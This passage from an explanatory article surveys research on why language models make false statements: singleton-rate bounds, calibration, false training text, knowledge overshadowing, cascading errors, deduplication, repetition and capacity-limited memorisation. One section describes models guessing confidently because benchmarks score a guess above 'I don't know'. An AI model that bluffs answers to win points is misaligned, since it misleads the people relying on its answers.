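The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is very small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ is the difference between the percentage of statements from the training source that have a probability above the threshold and the percentage of the model's own statements that have a probability above it.

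The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts adds 1/|E| to 2·err_iiv, but the model must have given that error a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least as much to err. If the classifier instead rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source, then, apart from the gap δ, the model must put 20% of its own probability on statements below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid statements can receive very little of that, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

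The bound can be close to the model's actual error rate. In one small example, 1,000 people appear equally often in a source. The model has learned 800 of their birthdays and has no information about the other 200, so it spreads their share of the probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects the 200 true dates along with the false ones, and makes no other mistakes. It misclassifies 20% of the valid statements and 10% of all statements. Since δ is zero, the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

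δ should be small after pretraining. Suppose that 80% of the source's statements lie above the threshold but only 70% of the model's do. Scaling up all the probabilities above the threshold, and scaling down the rest to compensate, would lower the model's average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the penalty changes as this scaling begins. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the penalty, so it should mostly close this gap if the model is flexible enough to be rescaled in this way.

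A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The bound requires a match at only one threshold.

### Counting the facts that appear once

The example assumed we knew that the data left out a fifth of the people. Nobody has a list of what a real corpus leaves out, but we can estimate how much is missing. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It estimates the chance of meeting something new from the number of things seen exactly once.

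Imagine a training set of 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of which concern a person whom no other statement mentions. Remove one statement at random. The chance that the other 999 lack that person's birthday is exactly 200 in 1,000. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the one removed, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone missing from the data. More formally, if each statement has probability qᵢ of being about person i, and there are N statements, then

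expected share of new statements about missing people = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^N

expected singleton rate = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(N−1)

The two differ by at most 1/N.

It remains to show that a model cannot judge statements about the missing people. Kalai and colleagues assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each true answer is random and unrelated to the others. Since the data reveal nothing about a missing person's birthday, we can pretend that someone draws the true date after training has finished. Suppose the classifier accepts 30% of the possible dates for that person. It then has a 70% chance of rejecting the true date, and it accepts 30% of the false ones on average, so its error rate is 50%. Any other percentage gives the same result. So err_iiv is at least about half the share of missing people, and doubling it gives the singleton rate, sr. The full theorem holds with a probability of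 at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The third term allows for bad luck in the sample. It is larger than 1 when N is 1,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a set that small, and 20% is only the expected figure. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would make at most about 20.1% errors on that amount of data, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

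In this theory, the model makes errors about people the data never mention. It may have learned all 200 birthdays that appear once, and their number matters only because it helps estimate how many others are missing. The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not of people. If 200 people appear once and 800 others appear ten times each, the rate is 200 out of 8,200 statements, or only about 2.4%.

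The 20% figure is illustrative, and the actual rate will vary with the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model that writes new ones should make up about half of them. Collecting more text may not help, because in many collections where a few items are common and most are rare, the share that appears once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The rule has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts repeat, and a simple model's hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50% as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

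### False birthdays and missing birthdays

Now let 2% of the birthday statements be false. Suppose people ask the model about each person as often as the source mentions them, and the model gives each date as often as that date appears in its data for the person. The model has data for 80% of the questions and answers 2% of those falsely, so these false answers make up 1.6% of all answers.

| Invented example | Wrong guesses about missing people | Copied false dates | All false answers |
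|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of statements false | 19.9% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| All false statements corrected | 19.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| False statements left in, but the model abstains on missing people | 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Correcting every error in the training data removes about one false answer in thirteen, while abstention removes more than nine in ten. The figure for correction may be too high, since a model that always gives the most common date would already ignore a false date outnumbered by true ones. Deleting errors would help less than correcting them, because a person whose only recorded birthday was false would join those with no birthday in the data.

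The comparison comes out the other way for popular myths, few of which appear only once.

### How a model can escape the bound

A model that just recites its training text makes no errors if that text is all true. In the example with 1,000 people, such a model would state only the 800 birthdays in that text. All of its statements would lie above the threshold, but only 80% of the source's would, so δ would be 20% and the bound would fall to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors. Both models predict new text badly, and pretraining would not produce them.

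So the theorem applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. In one of their proofs, they list all the models of a given class and define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. This shows that some conceivable version of the truth makes every model in the list wrong at least once, but not how often a model will be wrong about facts such as birthdays. The proof also counts a refusal to answer as an error. Kalai and colleagues answer claims that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample, a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

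Later training can move a model towards that behavior without changing the pretraining data. In OpenAI's results, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, in which a model can make fewer errors by giving up some calibration. However, calibration on multiple-choice questions is different from calibration in free writing. The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA likewise differed mainly in how often they abstained.

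Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the fact that models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine scored answers this way. They propose telling the model in the question itself that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring its answers as follows:

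- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 90%. A guess at a birthday, which gains 1/365 of a point on average under ordinary scoring, would lose almost 9 points on average. This argument covers what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how accurately a real model can estimate p. A model that estimates p badly will still make errors or withhold correct answers.

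The training text could also contain more abstentions, such as "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues include abstentions in their theorem, and a calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does. If the text has "I don't know" in place of half of the obscure birthdays, the model should still guess about half the time. Ordinary web text, however, contains few abstentions.

### Facts that follow a rule

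The singleton argument applies only to facts that nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't cover whether 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it on numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to get such questions wrong.

A model can also make errors because its design cannot represent the rule. The more general Is-It-Valid bound covers this case, along with any other model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that chooses each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and must be wrong at least half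 the time, however clean or plentiful its data. Better models remove such errors. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answers 1. The gap between Krestnikov's smallest and largest models on clean arithmetic data also fits this explanation.

Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to invent scholarly references, because most articles appear in many bibliographies, indexes and university web pages. Yet the models that Zhong and colleagues tested nearly always got authorship wrong for rarely cited papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain such errors, because a model has to store a great deal besides titles. The singleton rate is therefore only a minimum for the error rate, which may be far higher for facts that models store or retrieve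 badly.

### Dropping the calibration assumption

A model that is poorly calibrated might seem to escape the theory, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They look at the probability a model gives to statements that are absent from its training data, which they call its innovation rate. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that |U| statements are absent from the data, and that nothing in the data makes one absent statement more likely to be true than another. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

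hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

If a million statements are absent from the training data and at most 1,000 of them are true, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the model's new statements are false, because the model has no way of picking out the few true ones. If it spreads its probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, and if it concentrates its probability on a few statements, those are probably false.

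This result removes a weakness in one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, a term that grows with the size of the corpus. With the numbers above, that bound guarantees nothing once the corpus has more than about 1,000 statements, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala could remove the term only by adding another assumption, which Das and Srivastava do not need.

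The new result is also weaker because Das and Srivastava have to divide the share of facts missing from the data by K + 1 when they restate the result for calibrated models. If 20% of facts are missing and K is 1,000, the guaranteed hallucination rate is only about 0.02%.

The rule depends mainly on the assumption that all absent statements look equally likely. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a good model's new statements can nearly all be true. Das and Srivastava tested how well the rule holds when this assumption fails, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that people and language models judged not to be reviews. But a sentence that could not pass as a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the test provides little evidence about confabulation.

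### What false training text adds

All of these theorems assume that the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues expect "even higher error rates" when it isn't, though they do not calculate how much higher. They mention the copying of false statements as another cause of error but do not analyze it formally.

Mohsin and colleagues do give a formula. If a share η of the training examples is false, n is the number of examples and d is the model's capacity, they state that

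expected hallucination rate ≥ η × (1 − O(√(d/n)))

The O term shrinks as the data grow, so according to the formula, the hallucination rate can never fall much below η, however large the corpus. The paper derives its theorems but gives no derivation for this formula.

The formula is best read as a rough description of a base model that samples its answers. If such a model reproduces its training distribution exactly and 2% of the training statements are false, then 2% of what it writes will be false. But the formula cannot hold for every model. Priebe and colleagues proved that evenly spread errors don't necessarily reduce the accuracy of a classifier that always gives its most probable answer. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave random errors less probability than their share of the data. A model that abstains would also fall below the formula's supposed minimum.

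Mohsin and colleagues put the share of false claims in common web scrapes at 2–3%. They cite other research for this figure but don't explain how anyone measured it. Even if the figure and the formula were both right, they would account for only 2 or 3 percentage points of a model's error rate. False statements can do more harm than that because they can also lead a model to invent errors, as the planted capitals did, and none of these theorems sets an upper limit on such effects.

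### Frequent facts that displace rarer ones

The singleton theory doesn't explain errors about facts that appear several times in the training data. Common associations cause some of these errors, as in the Elton John example. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* describes how this effect grows. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named Kim Jong Un, a politician, because the country's name outweighed the word "singer".

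The researchers built training sets from randomly chosen tokens, so that no item contradicted another. The items followed a pattern like "Happy New" with the answer "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with the answer "Day", with the first kind more common than the second. An error consisted of giving the common answer to the rare prompt, as in "Happy Groundhog Year". The researchers divided the frequency of this error by how often the model gave the common answer where it belonged. When they raised the ratio of common to rare items, P, from 2:1 to 100:1, the resulting rate R followed

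R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the part that distinguishes the rare item. Formulas fitted to these artificial data predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average error of 8% of the actual rate, for example a prediction of 54% where the true figure was 50%.

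A difference in tasks may explain why the effect of size seems to conflict with Krestnikov's finding that larger models invented fewer errors on clean data. In arithmetic, applying the general rule gives the right answer, but when a rare item is an exception to a common pattern, a model that applies the pattern more readily is more likely to be wrong. The artificial data were designed to produce this conflict between pattern and exception, using prompts that differed only slightly. They therefore show that the conflict can happen and how it grows, but not what share of a chatbot's errors it causes.

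Lengthening a question made GPT-4o answer it incorrectly. When asked the chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened, the model correctly answered 0%. When the question described the box and its contents at greater length, still with a dead cat, the model answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. Correcting false statements in the training data would not prevent this error, since it can occur even when the data contains none.

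Changing how the model chooses its words can help. The researchers compared the model's predictions with and without the neglected word, then favored answers that depended on that word. On one set of artificial questions, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% without changing its training data.

### Errors that follow an earlier error

A wrong fact early in an answer can also lead to others. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then made a claim based on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false or unsupported later claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75.

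Two controls count against the explanation that the models had learned the correct facts but an early error made the true continuation improbable. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the same facts in a fresh question, the models got only 2 of 111 right. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact also worked about as well as replacing it with the right one. Later errors remained in 39.2% of answers with the different wrong fact and 45.4% with the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

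Part of the fall may come from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked ones that had gone on to make further claims, and almost any new continuation might contain fewer errors than those. So the size of the fall is a poor guide to how many false claims a model would avoid if cleaner training data gave it the right first fact. The researchers attribute the first errors to missing knowledge, but they did not search the training text, so some of those errors may have been copied from it.

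A second experiment put the false statement in the prompt. It compared two model families, Pythia and Mamba, which had the same training data but different designs for combining information across a text. Each prompt contained a list of statements, one of them false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and asked about that fact. The largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters, each recalled only 3 of 200 obscure facts. But when they were given the longer lists and asked about facts that both had answered correctly without a list, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. Having learned the right answer in training gave these models little protection against a false statement in the prompt, and the amount of protection depended on their design as well as their data.

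## Deduplication and the number of times a fact is seen

The theory of unavoidable errors associates facts that appear only once in the training data with a higher risk of error, and deduplication makes text appear less often. Deduplication removes repeated copies of both true and false statements, so it could reduce or increase confabulation, depending on what the copies say.

### How deduplication finds copies

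Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used two deduplication methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. The first finds identical passages by joining all the documents into one long string and sorting the string's suffixes (the pieces that run from some position to the end) alphabetically. For "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same words end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repeated passage. When two documents share a passage of at least 50 tokens, the method deletes it from one of them and keeps the rest of that document.

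The second method finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and compares the runs:

similarity s = runs that appear in both documents / runs that appear in either

Comparing every pair among 360 million web pages would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash turns each document into a list of 9,000 numbers. Two documents have the same number at a given place in the list with a probability of about s. The method splits the list into 450 groups of 20 and looks more closely at a pair if at least one whole group matches, which happens with probability

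1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that a pair of documents is flagged as possible near-copies is 0.04% at a similarity of 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. After a more exact check of the flagged pairs, deduplication keeps only one document from each cluster of near-copies.

About 3% of documents in the web collection C4 were near-copies of another document. The share was nearly 14% in a collection of news articles, often because several sites had published the same story, and only 0.4% in English Wikipedia. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4.

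Many near-copies were machine-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates. On Wikipedia, these included pages of sports results. The few words that differ on such pages are the facts, so removing near-copies may delete the only statement of a score.

### Copying, perplexity and test overlap

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without deduplication, then had each generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of a model's output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from its training set. With deduplicated data, the share was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

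Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, mostly stayed the same or improved. On Wikipedia text, the model trained without repeated passages did better by almost 3 points, whereas separate training runs of a smaller model differed by about 1 point. The researchers also found that 4.6% of C4's test set had near-copies in the training data, which makes models look better than they are. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test examples with near-copies in its training data and 24 on the others.

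None of these results measures factual accuracy, since a model can copy a true passage word for word or write a false sentence of its own. Lee and colleagues write that they did not investigate the harms of deduplication, and that some tasks, such as answering questions from memory, require memorization.

### Comparisons since 2021

In *Pythia*, the best-controlled later comparison, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one on The Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. Deduplication had "no clear benefit" on their benchmarks, some of which include science questions.

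Every model in the comparison trained on about 300 billion tokens. The original Pile has 334 billion tokens, so a model trained on each document 0.9 times on average. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so a model trained on each document about 1.45 times. A page that existed in five copies therefore went from being used about 4.5 times to 1.45, while a page without copies went from 0.9 to 1.45. With a fixed amount of training, deduplication makes models train less often on copied text and more often on everything else. Both sets of models are public, so researchers could still test which set produces more false statements.

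*Primus* (2025), which describes training data for cybersecurity, comes closest to a test of knowledge. Deduplication shrank a set of 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. Llama 3.1 8B did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity after training on the deduplicated set than after training on 0.23 billion tokens sampled from the original. But the deduplicated set covered nearly everything in the original, while the sample held only about a fifth of it, including duplicates, so the model may have done better because it read about more things.

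Builders of large web datasets have mostly tested how deduplication affects skills other than factual accuracy. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compared deduplication methods on three tests of language understanding and common sense. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that after copies were removed within each snapshot of the web, removing more across snapshots discarded 72% to 85% of the tokens and brought no improvement. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a dataset that still contained many duplicates, which did not seem to harm results. Nobody appears to have published the rate of false statements for a model trained on the same text before and after deduplication.

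### More documents, more right answers

The evidence is much better on how accuracy depends on the number of documents that support a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

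Questions with few matching documents might just be harder, so the researchers tested whether the documents themselves mattered. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the matching documents, which made up about 30% of C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, it did much worse on questions that had lost many documents and about as badly on questions that had lost only a few. This is the reverse of data cleaning, since most of the deleted text was presumably true. The experiment shows that the documents mattered, but not how much each additional one helps, because the researchers deleted all of them at once.

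The counts are also rough. In a sample of 300 matching documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts also don't separate copies of one page from pages that different people wrote.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how real and relevant the references were, from 0 to 1. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

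score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

P is the model's size in billions of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. A model with 70 billion parameters should score about 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.46 on one with 100,000. A model would need about 290 billion parameters to score 0.46 on the topic with 1,000 works. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores.

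The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The comparison exaggerates the effect of frequency, because a model asked to name ten works has over a million right answers to choose from on the first topic and only 32 on the second. The small models' failures look like guesses that follow a template. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

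### Repeating examples on purpose

If models do better on facts they see more often, repeating training examples might reduce confabulation. Miao and Kearns tested this on artificial data in which every statement was true, so every error in the models' output was a confabulation.

The researchers set the singleton rate by giving each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few very large ones. The chance that a fact gets at least x copies is x^−γ. If γ is 1, one fact in ten gets ten or more copies, and if γ is 3, only one in a thousand does. They then drew the training statements at random from all the copies. Raising γ therefore changes the set from one in which most facts repeat to one in which nearly every fact appears once. Because they kept the size of the set fixed, a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different facts to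 learn.

Miao and Kearns's simplest model learned from records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It predicted each item only from the one before, so it based the year on the genre and easily joined true pairs into a false record. Its hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate. In a second experiment, they kept the facts and the singleton rate the same but gave extra weight to about 6% of the statements, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Giving extra weight to every statement changed nothing, because the proportions stayed the same.

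They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, they used data with a singleton rate of 28% and repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The share of the model's biographies that were false fell by roughly 40%.

That widely quoted figure does not apply to the other kind of model in the study. Two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came late in training. Repetition at the start lowered their hallucination rate by 8–10% but made no difference to the T5 models. Repetition at both the start and the end did not help any of the models.

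### Why repetition helps and what it costs

Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it writes about them more often and writes less often about subjects where it has to guess. Suppose half of the facts a model states are ones it knows well and half are uncertain, and 60% of the uncertain ones are false. Its hallucination rate is 0.5 × 60%, or 30%. If repetition raises the share of well-known facts to 70%, the rate falls to 0.3 × 60%, or 18%, a 40% reduction. The model has still learned nothing new about the uncertain facts.

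Repeating facts makes the model less well calibrated, because those facts take up a larger share of its output than of the data it is supposed to match. Under the singleton bound, a badly calibrated model can make fewer errors. In a setting that Miao and Kearns recommend, hallucination fell by up to 38%, while miscalibration rose by up to 17% and training cost 1.5 times as much.

The gain also depends on letting the model choose its subject. When the researchers asked T5-Small for a particular person's details, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition began and then leveled off, while the error rate of an ordinarily trained model kept falling. A chatbot's tendency to write about other people doesn't help a user who asks about an obscure person.

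Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with simple word-sequence models and found that every new combination of facts the models produced was false. In that setting, a model can hallucinate less only by reciting its training data more. This explains much of the apparent conflict with the research on deduplication, because Lee and colleagues counted recitation as a fault, while Miao and Kearns' method works largely by making models recite more.

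Repeating a random 5% of real training data would also repeat some false statements, and the model would then be more likely to copy them.

### Copies and independent statements

The rest of the conflict comes from failing to distinguish copies of one statement, such as an obituary published on five websites, from separate statements of the same fact, such as a date of birth that five biographers each looked up. Deduplication keeps all five biographers' statements because their wording differs. The table shows how perfect deduplication would affect some invented examples.

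| Documents in the corpus | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obituary, on five sites, gives a birthday | 5 | 1 | The birthday becomes a singleton |
| Five separately written articles give a birthday | 5 | 5 | None |
| One article, on 90 sites, asserts a myth, and ten separate pages refute it | 90 false, 10 true | 1 false, 10 true | The myth's share falls from 90% to 9% |
| Ten separate pages assert a myth, and one article, on 90 sites, refutes it | 10 false, 90 true | 10 false, 1 true | The myth's share rises from 10% to 91% |

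Deduplication can therefore greatly reduce how often a myth that spreads by copying appears in the training data, and can even change which answer is the most common. But it does as much harm when the copied article is the correction, which may happen when many newspapers print the same agency report. Myths such as the one about cracking knuckles mostly spread in people's own words, so deduplication should barely affect them.

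Deduplication also doesn't catch every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorization of passages that appeared up to about 100 times in the original data, but not of those that appeared more often, perhaps because enough slightly different versions remained. A widely copied myth might survive in the same way.

The first row of the table makes deduplication look worse than it is. A dataset might contain 1,000 birthday statements, of which 100 are about people who appear once and 900 come from 180 obituaries with five copies each. The singleton rate is 10%. After deduplication, 280 statements remain and all are singletons, so the rate is 100%. But the data still cover the same 280 people, and the model still has to guess the birthdays of the same people missing from the data. The theory assumes that each statement is drawn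 independently from the source. Copies violate that assumption, so the singleton rate was misleadingly low before deduplication. Deduplication does not raise the true minimum error rate, and any harm has to come from the model learning a fact less well when it sees it once instead of five times.

### What a model learns from copies

Deduplication could plausibly make a model learn fewer facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts, such as details about a government of Mars, to the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each time the model saw a fact, the right answer became more probable, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text. The gains build up only if the model sees the fact again before forgetting it.

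Chang and colleagues showed a model some facts ten times in identical words and others in ten different wordings. The identical copies raised the probability of the right answer more at first, even on questions with new wording, but the model forgot those facts somewhat faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this faster forgetting is one reason deduplication helps. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because it replaced copies with paraphrases, while deduplication removes copies without replacing them.

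Varied wording has a clearer advantage over identical wording when a fact is repeated more often. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), identical text improved performance for about 20 exposures and then made it much worse, whereas paraphrases kept helping until about 40. This held only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and the size of the benefit depended on the training settings. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned 20 invented facts one after another. Afterward, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 if it had learned each from one repeated statement, and 36.8% if it had learned them from varied examples. The advantage may shrink as models improve, since *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that more capable models treat differently worded documents with the same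 meaning more like copies.

Heavy repetition also makes a model worse at predicting new text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied the number of documents, so that fewer documents meant more repeats of each. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when it saw each repeated document roughly 100 to 150 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repetition on two thirds of the computing power. Repeating many documents a few times did much less damage. The study measured average loss, which doesn't directly show how often a model makes false statements.

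A sensible policy would therefore be to remove the copies and then repeat selected documents a few times. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, does something like this. It keeps one document from each cluster of copies and uses the number of copies to decide how often to repeat it, up to ten times. Its quality filters rejected pages with a moderate number of copies less often than pages with none or very many, so the moderately copied pages are repeated most. This generally improved benchmark scores, including in languages where deduplication alone had done little. But the filters don't check facts, so a myth with a moderate number of copies would get the extra repetitions too.

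## Pruning and quality filtering of large corpora

Developers can show a model some facts more often by repeating chosen documents or by deleting much of the other text, as they do on a huge scale when they prune and filter web corpora. Deleting text can increase the number of facts a model memorizes even if every deleted statement was true.

### How many facts a model can hold

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so its size limits how much it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit with invented biographies. Each gave a person's date and city of birth, university, major and employer, all chosen at random so that a model could learn them only by memorizing them.

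Information is measured in bits, and picking out one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. The birth dates covered 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so there were 67,200 possible dates, and specifying one takes about 16 bits. A whole biography holds about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The 2-bit figure is rough; *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports 0.72 or about 2.2 bits per parameter, depending on how it treats the parameters that represent individual tokens.

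A large chatbot should therefore have enough capacity to store an encyclopedia. But most facts on the web appear far fewer than 100 times, and a model may fail to learn them even if it has the capacity to store them.

### Learning more by seeing fewer facts

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

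Suppose a model has room for 100 bits, and its training data contain 20 facts with 1,024 possible answers each, or 10 bits per fact. The model could learn ten facts completely, or it could learn 5 bits about each of the 20, which would narrow each answer down to 32 possibilities.

| What the model stores | Total training penalty on the 20 facts | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten facts completely, the other ten not at all | 100 bits | 10.0 |
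| Half of the information about every fact | 100 bits | 0.6 |

Both outcomes get the same penalty, so the training objective doesn't favor the first, although it gives far more right answers. Deleting ten of the facts from the data leaves the model enough capacity to learn the other ten completely.

The selection methods in *Cram Less to Fit More* use only the training loss. They skip facts that the model keeps failing to learn and put more weight on rarer facts that it can learn. On partly artificial datasets of unpredictable facts, this raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. GPT-2 Small (110 million parameters), trained from scratch on Wikipedia with selection, memorized 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with ordinary training. This matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

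The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than it sounds. That model was about 12 times as large but memorized only 1.3 times as many facts. If capacity had been the only limit, it should have memorized about 12 times as many. It probably saw most facts too few times to learn them, so giving more weight to rare facts may have helped the small model as much as saving space did.

The loss is also a poor indicator of whether a statement is true. A correct birth date that appears only once is as hard to predict as a misprinted one, so the rule cannot distinguish them. Popular myths are easy to learn, so the rule would mostly keep them. A lone mistake that contradicts a well-known fact has a high loss, so the rule might well remove it, but correct statements already outnumber such mistakes.

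### Questions about the deleted facts

A model that remembers more facts won't necessarily make fewer false statements, because people may also ask about the facts that the method deleted. The method doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know", so the model will presumably guess, as base models do when asked about anyone missing from their training data.

The model would usually have been wrong about the deleted facts anyway, since the method deletes facts the model was failing to learn. Suppose users ask one question about each of 1,000 facts, and a model trained without selection answers 300 correctly and guesses wrongly on 700. If selection raises the number of correct answers by the same factor of 1.3, the model answers 390 correctly and 610 wrongly. That is 13% fewer false answers, even though no false statements were removed from the training data. If the model had started with 600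 correct answers, the same factor would have raised them to 780 and cut the false answers by 45%, from 400 to 220.

These figures are calculated as if people asked about rare and common facts equally often. In practice, people ask more about common facts, which an ordinarily trained model tends to know already, so the benefit to users would probably be smaller.

### Text that slows the learning of other text

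Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when most of the training text is "junk". One eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. The table compares the useful knowledge stored per parameter with that of a model trained for 100 exposures without junk.

| The other seven eighths of the text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
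|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | as little as 5% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 300 | about 33% |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 1,000 | about 77% |
| The same, with a marker before useful text | 100 | about 50% |
| The same, with a marker before useful text | 300 | about 100% |
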